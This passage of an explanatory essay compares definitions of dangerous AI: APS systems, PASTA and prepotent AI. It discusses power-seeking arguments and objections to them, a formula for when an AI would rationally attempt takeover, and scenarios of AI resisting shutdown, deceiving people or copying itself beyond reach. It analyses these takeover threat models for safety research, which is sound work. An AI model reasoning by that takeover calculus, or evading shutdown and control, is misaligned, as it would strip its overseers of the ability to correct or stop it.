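Carlsmith assesses each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In the third and fourth, the power-seeking must come from a problem with the system's objectives. He compares what he calls misaligned behaviour to an employee cleverly stealing money from the company, which is a failure of objectives, rather than one giving a poor presentation, which is a failure of competence.

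Different parts of the definition of an APS system matter to each of the first five premises. The first premise requires all three properties to be achievable in one system. The second is mainly about planning and awareness, because Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate powerful skills but is uncertain whether they will want systems that also plan and understand power.

Some valuable tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to require either property. Carlsmith also warns that people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. For example, self-driving cars manage without much understanding of what is going on around them. Still, he gives three reasons to expect APS systems:

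- They would be useful. Running a company or a series of experiments seems to require choosing actions for their results in a complicated world.
- They may be the cheapest thing to build with the methods available. For example, training a system on large amounts of text from the internet makes it hard to limit what it learns about its own situation.
- Planning and awareness may appear by accident in a system that developers train hard enough to do something else.

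Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and he would find it a substantial comfort if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. Splitting the definition into parts has the advantage of making it clear that people might get much of the ability without the goals and understanding, and that doing so would reduce the danger. People who argue from "AGI" tend to treat all three as a package.

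In the third and fourth premises, planning and awareness connect a flaw in a system's objectives to power-seeking. Carlsmith said in his talk that misaligned behavior in some situation strongly suggests that the system would also seek power there. This is because the system is pursuing a problematic objective, and power is useful for most objectives. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means, or instruments.

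Advanced capability becomes important in the fifth premise, since power-seeking can't disempower humanity unless the systems are good at it. The sixth premise is a value judgement and doesn't depend on how anyone defines the systems.

### Necessary or sufficient?

Superintelligence is plausibly enough to make an AI system dangerous, but less capable systems could be dangerous too, and a definition that required superintelligence would miss them. Carlsmith preferred to set the capability bar low enough to include most systems whose power-seeking might matter, even if that meant including some weak ones.

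The low bar for counting as an APS system makes the first premise more likely to be true, because APS systems will arrive sooner than superintelligence. But it makes the fifth premise less likely, because systems that barely qualify might seek power and fail. A stricter definition would have the opposite effects. Judging the first premise with weak systems in mind and the fifth with superintelligence in mind would make the whole argument look stronger than it is.

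Carlsmith's doubt that any capability threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger is reasonable, because danger also depends on how many copies of a system there are, what they have access to and how well people can defend themselves. A million internet-connected copies of a system slightly worse than the best human hackers might be far more dangerous than one system slightly better than them on an isolated computer. The copies might fail Carlsmith's test while the isolated system passed, so even his low bar isn't strictly necessary.

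### Would an APS system seek power?

Nothing in the definition of an APS system implies that it will seek power. An APS system can see that power would be useful, but it might not be willing to do what it takes to get it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), made this into an objection by separating three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
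- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Thorstad thinks the argument for existential risk needs the third claim, but the usual arguments support only the first or second. He uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

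#### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would tend to seek power. In the best-known result, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their result implies that, for most ways of assigning rewards to situations, an agent does better by keeping its options open.

In a simplified case, an agent can either accept shutdown, a single state that it can never leave, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so an agent that cares about the long run would avoid shutdown in the other four. If the room had 99 states, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99 percent of cases.

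In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises three problems with using this result to predict a catastrophe. The first is that an agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering humanity. For example, it might keep its options open in order to save whales. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

The second is that developers might have an easy fix. Thorstad imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had 97 states, the room had two and shutdown had one, the same method of counting would imply that the agent goes to Dreamland 97 percent of the time. Defenders of the theorem could answer that a clever agent would consider counting sheep about as worthless as shutdown. But then we can't predict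 much about the agent's behavior from the number of states, and the original argument that it will avoid shutdown fails too.

The third problem is that the theorem is about what happens when someone shuffles an agent's rewards. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, so the argument has the same weakness as Critch and Krueger's comparison with a random planet.

These criticisms of the theorem are convincing, but they don't refute Carlsmith's argument, which is informal and doesn't depend on the theorem. The bank example is a more serious problem for him, because it applies to any inference from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek it".

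#### How bad would the objectives have to be?

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad also criticises the informal argument. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow humanity. To have such a reason, it would have to place far too little value on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much value on something else that this outweighed it.

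Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong objectives. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems. More capable systems seem to understand what people want. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

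This is good evidence that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but weak evidence about what a powerful system would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by telling them so. A dangerous system might give the same answer as a safe one.

Thorstad's third claim is also stronger than Carlsmith needs. It covers a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises require only that some deployed systems seek power and that their combined efforts succeed. Similarly, banks need security even though most people would never rob one. Thorstad could fairly reply that Carlsmith's third premise is more general, since it says that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy.

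The best reply is that the bank example may not apply to a system that could take power very easily. Robbing a bank means threatening people and risking prison. If an agent could gain power without any risk, and without doing anything it objected to, even a slight benefit would be enough reason. Carlsmith developed this reply in 2024, but in doing so conceded much of Thorstad's point.

### How Carlsmith revised the conditions

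Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out what would have to be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world. It keeps the three APS properties in some form, but divides them up and adds conditions about the AI's motivations.

| In the 2021 report | In the 2024 essay |
|---|---|
| Agentic planning | The AI can plan, its behaviour in this case comes from planning, and it sticks to the plan |
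| Strategic awareness | The AI understands the routes to takeover, and actually considers taking one |
| No requirement about the content or time span of its objectives | The AI cares about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to take over and use the power |
| Advanced capability | The AI's chance of success, and the routes open to it, make takeover better by its own standards than any alternative |

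The small change to strategic awareness is useful because an AI might know a lot about power and never consider seizing it. Similarly, a person asked to fetch a coffee knows roughly what a coup is but doesn't consider staging one to make sure of getting the coffee. Carlsmith suggests that developers might one day be able to filter out plans to seize power before an AI evaluates them.

The 2024 essay adds the requirement about time. In 2021, Carlsmith explicitly did not assume that an APS system's objectives were long-term. The essay gives the example of an AI that only cares about delivering coffee within five minutes, which has no reason to take over the world unless it can do so in that time. So an APS system can have no reason to seek takeover.

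The biggest change is the last one in the table. Carlsmith names five things that determine whether takeover is worth attempting. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, *T* the value it places on the world after a successful takeover, and *c* how much it minds what it would have to do on the way. Let *F* be the value it places on a failed attempt, and *B* the value of its best alternative to takeover. Put roughly as a formula, it will try to take over if:

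*p*(*T* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

Carlsmith applies this reasoning to an example he recalls from Bostrom, in which an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure it has succeeded, so *B* is 0.999, and takeover would make it completely sure, so *T* is 1. If takeover is certain to work and the AI doesn't mind doing it, it gains 0.001 by taking over, so it goes ahead. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that people will shut it down and destroy the paperclip if it tries. The left side is then only 0.99, so the AI should not attempt takeover.

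An AI with more ambitious goals might behave very differently. If it valued its best alternative at only 0.1 and had nothing to lose from failure, any chance of success above 10 percent would make an attempt worthwhile. (The values of *B* in both examples are invented.) How dangerous a system is therefore depends heavily on its goals and its alternatives, and the definition of an APS system includes neither.

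*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* concludes that the classic argument relies very heavily on the assumption that some AI could take over easily, almost certainly and in many different ways. The number of ways matters because of *c*. Developers might make an AI unwilling to lie, for example, but with enough options it could find a route to takeover that involved no lying, or nothing it classified as lying. If the only routes require deceiving people or hacking data centres, a fairly crude aversion to those things might stop it.

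An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some important tasks, which falls far short of being able to take over the world at will. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest for systems that barely qualify as APS systems and weakens for more capable ones. The low bar Carlsmith set in 2021 weakens the link between meeting the definition and seeking power.

Even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile. One commenter on the essay argued that an AI could lawfully sell its services and buy all the paperclips it wanted without fighting a war. This raises *B* in the formula. Another replied that lawful methods could also be disastrous, because AI systems might get politicians to legalise heat pollution and then build so many factories that they boiled the oceans.

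Carlsmith says in a footnote that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of paying too little attention to such trade-offs. He adds that he was already considering what an AI stands to gain and lose, and he lists Thorstad among those who had criticised the argument on similar grounds.

The most recent version of the report doesn't include a new definition. Carlsmith announced in March 2023 that he had cut the report to less than half its length, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included the shorter version in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection. Thorstad, one of the editors, objects to the argument. The chapter keeps the three properties and the six premises, though in the premises, as Thorstad reproduces them, "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems" replaces "APS systems". Although the chapter came out in 2025, Carlsmith wrote it more than a year before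 the 2024 essay, so the essay gives his later view of when such a system would seek power.

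## What is PASTA?

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced the term PASTA for one or more AI systems that together do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Unlike an APS system, PASTA only has to do this work and doesn't need to plan or understand power.

The work PASTA would automate includes everything people now do to get from a question to a working technology, such as reading papers, designing and running experiments, finding errors and planning how to manufacture the result. PASTA might be useless at many other tasks, such as teaching children, cutting hair or arguing in court.

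The definition doesn't specify how much faster science would become. Karnofsky expected a dramatic acceleration, but that is a prediction about PASTA that has to be argued for separately. Computers have already taken over most of the calculating and drawing that scientists did by hand a century ago, yet economic growth has stayed within its usual range. AI might take over the rest of the work just as gradually.

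### How PASTA might arise

Karnofsky first imagines a way of training PASTA that he considers wildly impractical. An AI plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", in which its moves include downloading papers, taking notes and designing experiments. A panel of people rates how much the AI is speeding up science, and the training process adjusts it towards moves that score well. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved by similar trial and error. But the panel might wait years to find out whether an idea was any good, far longer than it takes to finish a game of chess.

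He thinks developers are more likely to train separate AIs for separate roles. One might write papers, another criticise blueprints, and a third design manufacturing processes. People already do these jobs, so they could supply many examples of good work.

Other AIs could reduce the waiting by acting as judges. For example, one AI could judge whether old papers were original by looking at how later researchers cited them. Developers could use its verdicts to train a second AI to recognise originality from the text alone. The second AI could give instant feedback to a third that was learning to write papers. Once AIs could fill enough of the roles, developers could train manager AIs to divide up the work.

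AIs might also learn general skills, such as studying a textbook or brainstorming. Learning these would take a huge amount of trial and error, but an AI with them could learn chemistry about as efficiently as a student.

Karnofsky expects PASTA to emerge from many separate systems rather than a single project. Companies would sell these systems for different purposes, and at some point the systems on the market would together cover everything that used to require a human. PASTA might therefore have no launch date, and the company that supplied the last missing ability might not realise it had done so.

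### The feedback loop

Karnofsky had explained why automated research might cause explosive growth a month earlier. Karnofsky, in *The Duplicator*, borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. He uses it to illustrate a loop from economic theory:

1. People have ideas, and some of the ideas make work more productive.
2. The same number of people can then produce more food and other goods.
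3. The extra goods can support a larger population.
4. A larger population has more ideas, so productivity rises faster than before.

He gives an example with invented numbers. A hundred people produce 100 units of goods a year, and it takes 10 units to make one new copy of a person. The hundred people also have five ideas a year, which together raise productivity by 5 percent. In the first year the population grows by 10 percent. In the second year 110 people produce 1.05 units each, enough for 11.55 copies, so the population grows by 10.5 percent. If people keep having ideas at the same rate, and each idea helps as much as the last, the population will have tripled by the tenth year and will be growing by 20 percent a year.

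According to Karnofsky, the world economy may have followed this pattern for thousands of years, though researchers disagree about how well the data fit. The loop then broke at the third step. As people became richer, they began to have fewer children, so extra output made people wealthier without increasing the population. Growth stopped accelerating and settled at a roughly constant rate.

Today's computers help with research but can't do all of it, so the number of human researchers still limits the pace of innovation. That number grows slowly, because raising a child is expensive and training a scientist takes decades. PASTA would remove this limit, because extra output could pay for more chips and electricity to run more copies of the AI, and each copy would start with all of the original's knowledge. People could also run copies at different speeds or create them for a single task.

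The AI researchers might improve as well as multiply, because a PASTA system could edit itself to get better at research. Karnofsky thinks this might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly designs ever more intelligent AI, but his argument doesn't depend on it. AI could restart the loop even if it was only as good as humans at research and at finding cheaper ways to make more AI.

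The loop accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Karnofsky mentions this condition in a footnote to *The Duplicator*, and later writers have spent much of their effort trying to measure it. Growth would also have to stop eventually, because the galaxy's matter and energy are limited.

### Two dangers

One danger Karnofsky sees in PASTA is that it could invent technology capable of wiping people out, such as biological weapons or robot armies. People might use such weapons for their own purposes. This danger follows fairly directly from the definition, without any assumption about the AI's goals, because AI that can do all kinds of research can do research on weapons unless someone prevents it.

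The other danger is that PASTA systems might acquire objectives of their own. Developers train an AI by trial and error to get results, but they can't easily see what it is aiming for, because its inner workings are a vast set of numbers. Karnofsky imagines an AI that scores well for advancing technology, which often also gives it control of more electric power. The AI might start to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it was very capable. He compares this to human evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced many who care more about status or enjoyment. PASTA systems with such objectives might deceive people, try to defeat them, or fight each other.

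The claim that PASTA would have its own objectives needs a separate argument, because a collection of systems could meet the definition even if each one only completed the task it was given and had no further objectives. Karnofsky writes only that PASTA systems "could" have objectives, depending on the details, and refers readers to Carlsmith's report and other works for the argument that they would. Thorstad's objections to Carlsmith therefore also apply to this claim, but they don't apply to the danger that people would misuse PASTA.

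### What if people still have to do 1 percent?

Karnofsky himself raised the main objection to PASTA. In October 2021, his *Weak point in "most important century"* considered what would happen if AI could automate only 99 percent of the work. It might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get permission from regulators. The remaining 1 percent might then delay everything else.

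Suppose a discovery takes 100 weeks of work and AI takes over 99 of them. Even if the AI finishes its part instantly, one week of human work remains, so discoveries can come at most 100 times faster. If the AI is 50 times faster than people, its 99 weeks shrink to about two. The whole discovery then takes just under three weeks, which is about 34 times faster than before. In general, if people keep a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

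1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of work left at human speed | Speed-up if AI does the rest 50 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 8 times | 10 times |
| 1 percent | 34 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 percent | 48 times | 1,000 times |
| None | 50 times | No limit |

Karnofsky is right that the last few percent matter a great deal. But a hundredfold speed-up would still mean a century's worth of research every year, which would surely transform the world, so the arithmetic is a weaker argument against an extraordinary century than against unlimited acceleration.

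He also points out that even complete automation might leave AI waiting for the results of real-world experiments. This problem is more serious because waiting could take up far more than 1 percent of the time. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for patients to recover or crops to grow, automating everything else can at most double its speed. Waiting isn't a human activity, so an AI could meet the definition of PASTA and still be delayed by it.

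The calculation assumes that every discovery requires the same mix of tasks, no matter how easy some of them become. But a laboratory might simulate a thousand designs and build only the best one, which would reduce the human share. The share could instead rise if the easy discoveries ran out and the remaining ones needed more complex experiments.

Karnofsky accepts most of the objection and admits that he hasn't shown how anyone could remove all the bottlenecks. He replies that extreme automation might be needed in only a few industries. If AI could keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, the supply of energy, materials and computing power might grow explosively even if the rest of the economy changed little. An AI with the wrong objectives could then gain control of dangerous amounts of energy and materials.

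The reply makes the task smaller, because nobody has to automate medicine or law. But the arithmetic still applies within each industry. A solar panel factory can't double its output every month if people must approve each new site, or if one essential chemical comes from a plant that only people can run.

### ASARA and the software loop

Other researchers have since studied the automation of AI research alone, which may have fewer bottlenecks than other fields. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) analyse what they call ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which is AI that can fully automate AI research. It would not have to grow cells or build solar panels, and it could improve AI software without waiting for new chips.

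Davidson and Houlden also specify how much labour the automation would add, which Karnofsky had left open. They point out that a company could automate its research by replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. They settle on 30 AIs for each researcher, each as capable as that researcher but thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply the company's mental labour by 900.

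They guess that software would at first improve about 8 times faster than before, though the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 32. The speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because researchers duplicate each other's work and need computing power to test their ideas, and the model holds computing power constant. Their middle estimate is that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only about 23 percent. Multiplying labour by 900 is almost ten doublings, and ten increases of 23 percent come to about eight times the original pace.

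Whether progress would then continue to accelerate depends on a quantity called *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Roughly speaking, software has doubled when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement is equally useful for research. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is greater than 1, and more time if *r* is less than 1.

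Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from data showing that the efficiency of image-recognition software had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers, then made several adjustments. They also assume that *r* falls as software approaches its limits, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a human expert.

They then ran simulations with many combinations of these estimates. In about 60 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20 percent at least ten years did. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely sustain a coherent story, from the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers.

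Newer estimates of *r* are somewhat higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With the average values, each doubling of software would take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But for two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends below 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so they may partly reflect better hardware rather than researchers' work.

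#### Would AI researchers run out of computing power?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is true, but their two models gave opposite results.

In their main model, more thinking can largely make up for a shortage of computing power, so the shortage need not stop the acceleration. Their alternative model includes the fact that experiments on the most advanced AI need more computing power as that AI grows. In that model, more thinking hardly makes up for the shortage, and millions of AI researchers might have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

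The answer depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large systems. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already make some predictions from very small tests but can confirm the value of other methods only at large scale. They also note that training a leading model can take three months or more, which could slow the loop even if computing power were plentiful. So Karnofsky's bottleneck objection applies to ASARA too, although AI research involves much less waiting than medicine.

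#### Does automation have to be complete?

Karnofsky and the ASARA researchers assume full automation and ask what would follow. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead models AI research in which some tasks always require people, though their share shrinks as AI improves.

In the table above, the highest possible speed-up rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as the human share falls from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the share keeps falling, the limit keeps rising, and progress can go on accelerating although people never become unnecessary. Tadepalli finds that this requires two kinds of improvement, both fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

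- AI must become able to do more of the tasks. Otherwise the tasks that only people can do will eventually hold up the rest, however cheap AI becomes.
- AI must do more work with the same computing power. Otherwise a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption that the mix of tasks is fixed. It uses an elasticity of substitution to represent how far plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. When the elasticity is 0, the mix is fixed and the model gives the same upper limits as the table. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the model allows research output to rise by a factor of about 370 if 10 percent of tasks are left to people, and by a factor of more than 100,000 if 1 percent are. These limits assume unlimited AI labour, and nobody has observed a laboratory in anything like those conditions, but the 100-times limit still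 depends heavily on assuming a fixed mix.

Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli finds that a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations. The acceleration requires a rate of return greater than 1 on each kind of improvement. The central estimate is 3.45 for AI's range of abilities but only 1.07 for its efficiency, and both could plausibly be below 1. Whether the acceleration occurs depends mostly on efficiency. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

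If Tadepalli is right, Karnofsky's definition is stricter than his argument requires. Research could accelerate explosively before any set of AI systems qualified as PASTA, if the human share shrank fast enough. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it doesn't address the objection that AI researchers might be stuck waiting for results.

### Would broad automation matter more?

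In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, argue that automating research is the wrong thing to focus on. They agree that automating all research would be very valuable and might add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but they expect AI to contribute more by doing ordinary jobs.

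They estimate that research and development has caused only about 20 percent of the growth in American workers' productivity since 1988, or about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 percent annual growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so an AI that could do any job would create far more value in other work than in research.

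Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do, taken from an American survey of occupations, and judged that only six required abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one did. The most important was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. They conclude that by the time AI can do everything a scientist does, it will already have taken over a large share of other jobs.

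The argument about economic value does little to weaken Karnofsky's case. For his case to hold, automated research must be enough to transform the world, but it doesn't have to be the most profitable use of AI. A laboratory that designed a deadly virus could matter enormously while contributing almost nothing to the economy. The 20 percent figure also describes a period when the number of researchers grew slowly, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if that number suddenly rose a thousandfold.

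The argument about difficulty is a bigger problem for Karnofsky, who preferred PASTA to AGI partly because it seemed narrower. If research requires skilled hands, good eyesight, teamwork and the ability to manage long projects, AI that can do all of this may not be much narrower than AGI.

ASARA largely avoids this problem, because AI researchers work mostly on computers. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, since it is digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies understand best. Anthropic has reported that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. This is some evidence against Erdil and Barnett's prediction that ordinary jobs would be automated first, at least for AI research. It is much weaker evidence about medicine,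 where someone still has to handle the toxic materials.

Percentages like these also depend on how someone divides the work into tasks. The occupational survey is too coarse for AI research, since almost everything an AI engineer does involves computer software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* therefore proposes a detailed list of AI researchers' tasks, which could be used to track how many of those tasks AI has taken over. Without an agreed list, two people could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether AI had automated 90 percent of its work or 99 percent. By the arithmetic above, the limit would be 10 times in the first case and 100 times in the second.

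## How do the three definitions differ, and what does each leave out?

An agreed list of research tasks would help people judge whether a set of AI systems amounted to PASTA. But the list wouldn't show whether the systems understood the effects of gaining power, which matters for the APS definition, or whether people could stop them, which matters for the definition of prepotent AI.

| Term | What the definition fixes | What it leaves open |
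|---|---|---|
| APS system | Skill at some tasks that bring power, and a way of choosing actions | What the system wants, and whether people can stop it |
| PASTA | A job: all the human work needed to speed up science and technology | How the systems think, what they want, and whether people can stop them |
| Prepotent AI | An effect: a vast change to the Earth that people cannot stop | Which abilities or goals produce the effect |

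The three definitions call for different evidence. Deciding whether something is an APS system would mostly require studying the system itself. Looking for PASTA would require checking what work people still do in laboratories. Deciding whether an AI is prepotent would require studying both the AI and everyone who might try to stop it.

### Four test cases

All three definitions allow the AI to be a collection of programs, so the number of programs doesn't separate them. These four cases do.

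| Case | APS system? | PASTA? | Prepotent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tools that together automate science but pursue nothing between tasks | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| A superhuman strategist on servers its owner can switch off | Yes | No | Not while the switch works |
| A fast self-replicating machine with no general intelligence | No | No | Yes, if it is fast enough |
| A slow handover of the economy to many ordinary AI systems | Some parts perhaps, probably not the whole | Only if it includes all research | Not at first, perhaps later |

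The research tools could meet the planning requirement for an APS system, because Carlsmith says that a system can be an agentic planner once someone gives it a task, even if it has no other continuing objectives. For example, a tool that works out a series of experiments to find a better battery is planning while it works.

Strategic awareness is the condition in doubt. A tool whose model of the world covers only battery chemistry can't represent the effects of gaining power over people. But something has to decide which projects get money and laboratory time, and a tool might need to understand budgets, rivals and regulators to do that well. In a 2025 essay from a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith writes that people can probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AI that lacks strategic awareness or doesn't plan. He adds that if developers build an agent out of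 safer parts, his analysis still applies to the whole agent.

The tools are probably not prepotent, because people could stop giving them tasks. But the tools might design a machine that nobody could stop. Critch and Krueger do not specify when one system counts as causing what another does, so it is unclear whether designing such a machine would make the tools themselves prepotent.

**The strategist** is an APS system no matter how secure its servers are. It isn't PASTA, because it can't do a chemist's work. It isn't prepotent either, even if it talks its owner into leaving it on, because the definition of prepotence assumes that every human, including the owner, suddenly wants to stop the AI.

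If the strategist copies itself to computers that nobody can find, and can transform the world from there, it becomes prepotent without becoming any smarter.

Small solar-powered robots that do nothing but turn soil and rock into more robots would be prepotent if they spread faster than people could destroy them. Carlsmith discusses self-replicating threats in a footnote, citing germs, computer viruses and "grey goo", an imagined swarm of tiny machines that consume everything to make copies of themselves. He thinks they resemble power-seeking AI more than nuclear contamination does, but lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

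The robots may not count as AI, because Critch and Krueger require an AI system to make decisions automatically, and a machine that copies itself as blindly as a virus hardly decides anything. A program that copied itself onto every computer might fall outside the definition for a different reason. It would do enormous damage, but it might not change the Earth as much as farming and industry have.

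Critch returned to the machine economy of ARCHES in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where he called it a "production web". In his scenario, companies have to automate to keep up with their competitors. The automated companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that they are doing harm. By the time people are sure that the companies threaten their survival, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs to be shut down. People eventually run out of something they need, such as oxygen.

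In one version, governments can't close the web without fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Oddly, the web isn't prepotent insofar as the obstacle is other people, because nobody would fight to keep it open if everyone agreed to close it. It becomes prepotent only when machines could keep it running against the wishes of all humanity.

It is also unclear whether the web as a whole is an APS system. Carlsmith allows that systems that do not plan individually could together form a planner. But he excludes forest fires, which spread reliably, because nothing in a fire comes close to planning with a model of the world. An economy that competition pushes towards ever more production seems more like the fire, though individual companies within it might well be planners.

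The first three cases show that the definitions cover different sets of systems. Proving that PASTA will be developed wouldn't prove that an APS system will be, and neither would have to be prepotent.

### Is prepotence a weaker condition than AGI?

Critch and Krueger present prepotence as a property sufficient to make AI an existential risk. On the web page for their report, Critch also calls it "weaker than human-level AI, AGI, or superintelligence". In logic, one condition is weaker than another if everything that meets the stronger one also meets the weaker one, but not the reverse. For example, being a mammal is weaker than being a dog. If prepotence were weaker than AGI in this sense, every AGI would be prepotent.

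On most definitions of AGI, an AGI need not be prepotent. An AI with all the mental abilities of an average office worker, running on a single computer, might well count as AGI, but it wouldn't transform the Earth, and anyone could unplug it. Even HLMI doesn't guarantee prepotence, because machines might do every job better and more cheaply than people while people could still shut them down. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable, but that isn't part of the definition of superintelligence.

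A prepotent AI doesn't have to be an AGI either. The self-replicating robots could be prepotent even if they couldn't hold a conversation or learn to play draughts. Prepotence requires less cognitive ability than AGI but more power, so neither implies the other.

Critch probably meant only that an AI doesn't need a broad range of abilities to be prepotent, which is true and important. But it doesn't follow that prepotent AI will arrive before AGI. It might if one narrow ability is enough and is easy to build. It might also arrive long afterwards, or never arrive, if people keep the ability to shut AI systems down.

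### Defining AI by its effects or by its features

A definition based on effects has the advantage of covering every route to the effect, including routes no one has discovered yet. The robots, the production web and an escaped strategist have almost nothing in common as machines, yet all of them could be prepotent.

Defining dangerous AI by its effects has the disadvantage of assuming what people most want explained. Carlsmith avoided the term "transformative AI" for this reason, since the transformation is "the result, not the cause". He accepts that one could talk about AI systems that cause existential catastrophes without mentioning planning or objectives. But one would still have to explain why anyone should expect AI to behave that way.

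A little probability makes the problem clearer. Let *C* mean that AI changes the Earth on a vast scale and people can't stop it. Let *D* mean that people deploy AI that meets some definition. Then:

P(*C*) = P(*D*) × P(*C* if *D*) + P(not *D*) × P(*C* if not *D*)

If *D* refers to prepotent AI, then P(*C* if *D*) is 1 and P(*C* if not *D*) is 0, because prepotent AI is defined as AI that brings about *C*. The formula then reduces to P(*C*) = P(*D*), which doesn't help anyone estimate how likely *C* is.

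If *D* refers to APS systems, the formula divides the problem into parts that people can study separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 percent chance that people deploy APS systems, a 10 percent chance of *C* if they do, and a 5 percent chance of *C* if they don't. The total chance of *C* is 0.06 + 0.02, or 8 percent. A quarter of that comes from futures without APS systems, which an argument about APS systems alone would miss. Such an argument would also miss futures in which people deploy APS systems but something else causes the disaster.

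Another disadvantage of defining AI by its effects is that the effects depend on the rest of the world as well as on the AI. It can also be unclear when the definition is first met. Suppose this year's AI would make itself unstoppable over ten years, but next year's more capable AI would do so in one. People might call this year's AI prepotent because of what it would eventually do, or they might reserve the word for the AI that became unstoppable first. Two people who agree about everything that will happen could therefore give different dates for the arrival of prepotent AI.

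Definitions based on features postpone this problem more than they avoid it. Carlsmith's test of advanced capability already depends on which skills bring power in today's world. His 2025 essay compares stopping AI from taking power to preventing crime, which people do partly by making crime difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. How difficult it is for an AI to take power depends partly on society's defenses, which are not features of the AI.

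The essay also describes what Carlsmith calls "global vulnerability conditions", in which people remain in power only because they succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, or because systems with a real chance of taking power choose not to. The term describes a situation rather than a particular AI. Suppose a thousand companies each run a superhuman strategist and rely on the other strategists to restrain it. Perhaps none is prepotent on its own, but people would be in serious danger if the strategists worked together against them, or if each stopped taking instructions.

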